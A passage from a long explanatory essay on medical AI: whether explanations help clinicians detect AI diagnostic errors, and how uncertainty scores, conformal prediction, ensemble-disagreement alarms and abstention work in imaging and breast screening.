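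A second experiment by the same group had a better result. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a camera tracked their eyes. This time the tool was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the tool's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

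Every dermatologist first saw the images without explanations and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images in the same order with explanations. Some of the 2.8 points could therefore come from practice. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering the examples.

The dermatologists' accuracy on wrong outputs was not reported, but the change can be worked out for the 25 who did the experiment on site. They made 400 diagnoses in each round. Diagnoses that agreed with the tool rose from 342 to 355, and correct diagnoses rose from 336 to about 345. With two possible diagnoses, each extra agreement with a right output adds a correct answer, and each extra agreement with a wrong one removes a correct answer. If the tool's diagnoses were the same in both rounds, agreements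 with right outputs rose by about 11 and agreements with wrong ones by about 2. These numbers are small, and the improvement in this group was not significant, but nothing in them suggests that the explanations exposed errors.

With explanations, the dermatologists' eyes settled on about 17 points when they agreed with the tool and 23 when they disagreed. Both figures were higher than without explanations, so the dermatologists were not accepting outputs blindly, but they still caught no more of the tool's mistakes.

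### Who is reading the explanation

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests that expertise explains some of the conflict between results. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researchers showed images of skin conditions to laypeople and primary care clinicians. Both groups also saw an AI prediction, sometimes with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation.

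The language model's explanations strengthened the tool's effect on laypeople's accuracy, whether the tool was right or wrong. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 13.4% when the tool was right, more than with a bare prediction. When the tool was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for a bare prediction. Explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers. Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

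If these figures are percentage points, AI with written explanations would help laypeople on average as long as it was wrong less than 39% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong model hurts laypeople more than a right one helps them, and that they did better overall only because the models were very good.

Clinicians were much harder to mislead. They improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a language model's explanation, but the difference was not significant. With explanations, their confidence better predicted whether they were right. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. Consistent with this, people who saw the explanation before making their own attempt deferred to the tool more.

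The two groups also did different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, so accepting a wrong output meant giving up the right answer. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses, so they could add a tool's wrong suggestion without removing their own diagnoses.

Other experiments don't show that training reliably protects clinicians. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians with the most experience examining magnified moles gained the most from explanations, while a group who rarely examined them became less accurate. The 2025 experiment found no link with years of experience. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most from sound explanations and lost the most from shuffled ones. Biased models misled the participants in Jabbour's study, even though all of them were practising clinicians.

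The kind of error probably matters as much as the kind of reader. Zewe reports that people did much better than AI on images with atypical symptoms or unrelated features, while AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. A doctor can catch a mistake if the image contradicts the output. But if a biased model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe, the mistake is believable, and the X-ray may not be clear enough to refute it.

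### Error rates in experiments and in clinics

Researchers need plenty of wrong outputs to measure how people respond to them. The supposed tool for the 220 physicians was wrong in 25% of cases, and the tool in *Fool Me Once?* was wrong in 30%. Because the net gain depends on the error rate e, the rate researchers choose can affect which format appears better.

Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between text alone and text with a map. The tool was wrong in 30% of cases, so if the two were exactly equal, text alone's 7.3-point disadvantage on wrong outputs must have been balanced by an advantage of about 3.1 points on right ones. If the tool had been wrong in only 10% of cases, overall accuracy would have been higher with text alone by 0.9 × 3.1 − 0.1 × 7.3, or about 2 points. Researchers testing that tool might have recommended text alone, even though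 readers would have been just as bad at noticing errors.

This calculation assumes that clinicians would treat a wrong output the same way however rare it was, but they might not. A clinician who has caught several mistakes in an hour has reason to stay alert, while one whose tool is nearly always right may stop checking. The loss on wrong outputs would then be larger than the experiments suggest.

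Many tools also have different error rates for different outputs. In MASAI, most flags were false and nearly all dismissals were right. If a radiologist treated a score of 10 as a claim that the woman has cancer, the error rate e would be about 93% for those women. If explanations changed her accuracy as much as in the experiment with boxes, by +7.5 points when the output was right and −2.5 points when it was wrong, the net effect would be 0.07 × 7.5 − 0.93 × 2.5, a loss of 1.8 points. The chest X-ray figures may not apply to mammograms, but the sign of the result depends mainly on the error rate. An explanation that makes people slightly more willing to agree can help when a tool's outputs are mostly right and do harm when its flags are mostly false.

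Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which a screening programme would not. If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a programme might welcome an explanation that made radiologists accept more flags, even if accuracy fell somewhat. Attaching the same explanation to dismissals would do more harm than good if it led radiologists to miss a few more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms. Experiments would be more useful to such a programme if they reported wrong flags and wrong dismissals separately.

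### Fewer right outputs rejected

The favourable results show that explanations can reduce under-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested this with 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They did this in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

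Rejecting correct outputs hurt performance more than accepting wrong ones, and was associated with high uncertainty about the case. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved both accuracy and confidence, particularly for the more difficult scans that showed bleeding, but they didn't save reading time.

How much more harm under-reliance does than over-reliance depends on how often the tool is right. If it is right nine times in ten, clinicians have nine times as many chances to reject a right output as to accept a wrong one. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 would be right and 100 wrong. Going by the rates in the experiment with 220 physicians, those given global explanations would miss the diagnosis in about 132 of the 900 cases, and those given boxes on the image would miss about 65. In the 100 cases with wrong outputs, physicians would diagnose about 26 patients correctly with global explanations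 and 24 with boxes. The improvement with boxes therefore comes from patients about whom the tool was right.

The results for one of the eight X-rays suggest how a box can do this. The patient had a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. When the tool correctly reported the fracture, 46% of physicians with a global explanation made the diagnosis, compared with 64% of those who saw a box. A box shows a physician where to look, which a picture of another patient's broken rib doesn't, and once she sees the break she no longer has to rely on the tool's report.

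## Uncertainty scores and second checks on single outputs

A clinician given an explanation still has to work out whether the output is wrong. Software can instead estimate how likely the output is to be wrong and report only that. A radiologist might see a dismissal marked "uncertain", with no reason given. She has no explanation to interpret, and researchers can measure how well the warning works by counting wrong outputs with and without it.

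### Where a warning can come from

The easiest warning to obtain is the model's confidence. A network that classifies images usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible diagnosis, and developers often treat the largest as its confidence. These numbers tend to be too high. If only 80 of 100 diagnoses with a confidence of 95% are right, a developer can relabel them as 80%, but relabelling doesn't change which outputs rank as least certain. So if a network's confidence is as high for its mistakes as for its correct outputs, it will still give no warning.

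A confidence of 50% can also mean either that half of all patients with such images have the disease or that the training data contained hardly any such images. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the study with 59,400 ovarian tumour models, calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It would remain even with the best possible model. The paper calls the second kind epistemic, because it comes from not knowing what the best model is.

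Software can flag unfamiliar patients by measuring how far a new image lies from the nearest training images and warning when the distance is large. That might catch a child's scan sent to a tool trained on adults. But the output for an unfamiliar case may still be correct. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two methods that compare whole datasets, using business records from around the COVID-19 pandemic. Both methods detected a change in every prediction task. The change did no harm in some tasks, but in others, ranges meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time did so as little as 12% of the time. Neither method could distinguish the harmful changes from the harmless ones. Outputs for familiar cases can also be wrong. Biopsy clips are common on mammograms, so a mark from one would probably not trigger a warning.

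A hospital can also run several models on the same image and count how many agree with the tool, but this works only if the models make different mistakes.

Developers can turn any of these signals into a rule for abstention, under which the tool gives no output in doubtful cases and hands them to a clinician. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, recommend a form of this called selective classification. The developer uses cases with known diagnoses to find a confidence threshold λ for which, with high probability,

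P(output is right | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the hospital will tolerate. A stricter α leaves fewer outputs, and if too few test cases remain above the threshold, the developer can't guarantee much about them. Barreñada and colleagues think a tool could start by abstaining whenever its estimate rests on the equivalent of fewer than 10 patients. That rule covers only estimation uncertainty, the smallest kind in their own study once the samples were large.

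### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a tool gives probabilities for three causes of breathlessness: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

1. The hospital collects 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developer didn't use for training.
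2. For each patient it calculates s, which is 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the true diagnosis. A large s means that the tool did badly.
3. It ranks the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest. In general this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of patients and α is the permitted error rate. Suppose the value is 0.8.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which s would be 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

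If a model gives a patient probabilities of 65% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for COPD, the prediction set is "pneumonia or heart failure". If the probabilities are 92%, 5% and 3%, the set contains only pneumonia. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* applies this procedure to coronary artery disease.

The guarantee holds because the new patient's s for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even with a poor tool, which just produces larger sets. But the 100 patients must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. A patient from a different population breaks this condition.

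The guarantee can then fail badly. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had it. The target was 90% coverage. The sets contained the truth for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease. One model gave a single definite answer for each Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same share as if it had called them all diseased. This was a stress test, since seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. Still, a doctor who saw those answers would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Fresh calibration can help, as in a test on tissue images where Mehrtens and colleagues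 restored the promised coverage with 1,000 images from the new hospitals.

Even a valid guarantee may not help a doctor choose between "benign" and "malignant", because the set may contain both. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool meets a 90% target if it gives 80% of patients one correct answer, 10% one wrong answer and 10% both answers. It also meets the target if it gives 90% of patients both answers and the rest one wrong answer, even though every set with one answer is then wrong. A doctor therefore can't assume that a set with one diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right. With more possible answers, sets can also include unlikely ones, and *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that this happened often with cervical cell images, although the sets reliably contained the right class.

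### Coverage on average and coverage for each kind of patient

The 90% is an average over all patients, known as marginal coverage. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 45% of the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 55% of patients in the smaller group. A doctor who knows which patients belong to that group can ignore the 90% figure for them, but if nobody has checked coverage by group, she will quote it to every patient.

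What she would like is conditional coverage, in which the guarantee holds for patients with exactly these features:

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where X stands for the patient's features, Y for the true outcome and C(X) for the set.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows how far this is from being achievable. The paper covers numerical predictions, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and distribution-free methods, which assume nothing about how features and outcomes are related. Earlier work had established that if features vary continuously, a distribution-free method with conditional coverage must give ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient. No two patients have exactly the same features, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like this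 one respond quite differently from the most similar patients.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the demand. Coverage would have to reach 1 − α only in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all patients. There is a crude way to do this, which is to raise overall coverage to 1 − αδ. If α and δ are both 10%, overall coverage has to be 99%. The ranges then fail for 1 patient in 100, and even if all the failures fall in the same tenth of patients, they affect only 10% of that tenth. The price is much wider ranges for everybody. The main theorem shows that no distribution-free method can do essentially better, because the average length of its ranges must be at least the smallest value, for c between 0 and 1, of

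(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that would give overall coverage p if the distribution were known. Setting c to 1 gives the crude solution. Smaller values describe variants that return an empty range for some patients at random, which no doctor would want.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that makes no assumption about which patients resemble each other. If outcomes change gradually with age or blood pressure, some methods approach conditional coverage as data accumulate. But the statement about an individual patient then depends on assuming this gradual change, and someone has to decide which resemblances count, as in the reference class problem.

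A hospital can also choose patient groups in advance and calibrate the uncertainty ranges separately for each group, which is similar to multicalibration. Each group needs enough patients. A range as wide as the largest error among n earlier patients covers the next patient's true value with probability n/(n + 1), so five patients can support at most 83% coverage, and 95% coverage requires 19.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on forecasts of test results in Alzheimer's disease. The table shows coverage in a cohort of 400 people when the target was 95%.

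| Group | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| People with two copies of the risk gene APOE4 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| People with more severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Separate calibration did badly in the small groups because they contained too few patients. The common calibration did badly for people with more severe dementia because their forecasts had more large errors, and extra data would not fix that. The combined method reuses more patients for calibration and can treat the common range as a minimum. It came close to the target, but in the two smaller groups its ranges were about 1.6 times as wide. Across two cohorts, a standard method fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target.

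The sets can fall short of the promised accuracy in the groups where errors matter most. In a test on skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the sets contained the true answer more often than promised for harmless moles and less often than promised for melanomas. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes similar gaps in hospital records. Methods that adapt the sets to similar patients sometimes narrowed those gaps, but often made the sets much larger and the results less stable.

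### An error alarm as a test

Any of these signals becomes an alarm once someone chooses a threshold for it. The alarm is then a test for wrong outputs, with its own sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. For example, a tool might give 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, with an alarm that catches 80% of them but also fires on 10% of the right ones.

| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
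| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

An alarm raises the chance that the output is wrong from 5% to 30%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.2%. Most alarms are still false, so reversing every output with an alarm would correct 40 wrong outputs in 1,000 but make 95 correct ones wrong. Alarms are also less reliable when the tool is more accurate. If it gave only 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same alarm would be right 8 times and wrong 99 times.

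The benefit therefore depends on what the clinician does next. Suppose she reviews all 135 cases, corrects half of the 40 errors and wrongly overturns a fifth of the 95 right outputs. She would then fix 20 errors and introduce 19 new ones. She may also be less likely to catch the 10 errors without an alarm if she reads those cases less carefully.

An alarm makes most sense for outputs that are plainly right or wrong, such as "there is a bleed on this scan". But if a tool gives a woman a 7% risk of cancer and she turns out not to have it, that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

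### Alarms for brain-bleed detectors

Hospitals use commercial software to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, but they usually can't examine how the software works internally. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built an alarm at Stanford that works without that access. They trained five other networks for the same task, ran them alongside an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 scans, and counted how many of the five agreed with the tool on each scan.

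| | Tool wrong | Tool right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network disagreed | 454 | 848 | 35% |
| All five agreed | 138 | 1,479 | 9% |

Treating any disagreement as an alarm flagged 77% of the tool's errors and 36% of its correct outputs. Disagreement was most common over subtle bleeds and over calcium or tumours that look like blood. The 138 unanimous errors usually involved very faint bleeds or very convincing mimics. The accuracy that Fang and colleagues report for dismissals suggests that 117 of the 138 were missed bleeds.

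They also tried a stricter alarm, which fired on a flag if at most two of the five networks agreed with it and on a dismissal only if none did. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms at three levels of prevalence. The gains are calculated on the assumption that radiologists correct every error the alarm points out.

| Scans with a bleed | Flags: gain / false alarms | Dismissals: gain / false alarms |
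|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Where bleeds are rare, many flags are false, so an alarm on flags has many errors to catch. Nearly all dismissals are right, so most alarms on them would be false. A hospital might still want alarms on dismissals, because a missed bleed can be fatal and a false alarm only leads to a second look. The hospital would also need many labelled scans to train the extra networks. Fang and colleagues used 18,370, although the benefit levelled off after about 10,000.

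A confidence score takes fewer resources, but it helped less in a German test. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues ran a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head scans (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, 2026). Its score runs from 50% to 100% and combines the distance from the decision threshold with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. Flagging every output below 60% sent 73 more scans to a radiologist and reduced the number of missed bleeds by 3, to 16, though other counts in the paper would make the reduction 4 or 7. Either way, most of the missed bleeds had scores above 60%. The researchers also chose that threshold after trying ten on the same scans, so it might do worse on others.

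### Abstention in breast screening

The largest of these evaluations used a model from ScreenPoint Medical, the company behind Transpara. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes work by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. For each examination, the model gave a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty based on the average probability for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, the model's result alone determined whether the woman was recalled. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

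The software decided 38% of cases alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The software's AUROC was 0.96 for outputs classed as certain and 0.87 for the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. Cancer was about equally common in both groups, so the measure was not simply a measure of cancer risk. Outputs were classed as uncertain more often for younger women with dense breasts.

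Under the new strategy, only one cancer that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed on a "certain" output, with no radiologist reading the mammogram. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with calcifications that proved to be ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist had also seen nothing suspicious, but the second had, and she was recalled after arbitration.

This was a replay of old readings, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the cases the software had passed to them. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was more uncertain about. So when the software abstains, the radiologist who takes the case may also get it wrong.

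Smaller studies test what readers do with the warning. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that Manisha Bahl and her colleagues presented in December 2026. It sorts mammograms into reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain outputs, and radiologists should rely on their own assessment for the uncertain ones. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The negative predictive values were 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%, respectively.

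These are large differences, but the last figure means that a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC didn't differ significantly from unaided reading. Because AUROC was similar, part of the gain in sensitivity may come from readers being more willing to recall women. That should also produce more false alarms, which a small study could miss. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and validation in varied populations.

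### Knowledge of one case or a better group

A warning beside one woman's output gets its meaning from counting errors across a group of outputs, even though it looks specific to her. When all five networks agree with the bleed detector, the radiologist learns that this output belongs to a group in which 9% were wrong, compared with 20% among all the scans. The 52-year-old Dutch woman's output belonged to a very reliable group and was still wrong. Barreñada and colleagues argue that health AI will always give group-level estimates, however narrow the group. The same applies to estimates of uncertainty, which can also be wrong, and a second alarm to check the first would need its own error counts.

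Arguably, agreement among networks often passes the counterfactual test, as an eyewitness report does, because larger bleeds produced more agreement. But in the 138 unanimous errors, the networks were all wrong, often because of the same faint or deceptive feature, and on the screen their agreement looked the same as in the 1,479 cases where they were right.

A radiologist who recognises that the AI has marked a metal clip is also relying on knowledge about a group, since she has learned that clips aren't tumours. But she knows what is wrong with the output, so she can discard the mark, keep reading the rest of the image and judge whether an earlier mammogram would add anything. An alarm that gives no reason doesn't let her do this. If she finds a dense breast hard to read and the alarm also fires, the dense tissue may have caused both warnings, and she would count it twice if she treated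 them as independent.

Separating the scans on which the networks agree from the rest is still useful, above all for deciding which scans to read again. At the rates in the Stanford study, a radiologist would find about 349 wrong outputs by rechecking 1,000 scans on which at least one network had disagreed, and about 85 by rechecking 1,000 on which all the networks agreed.
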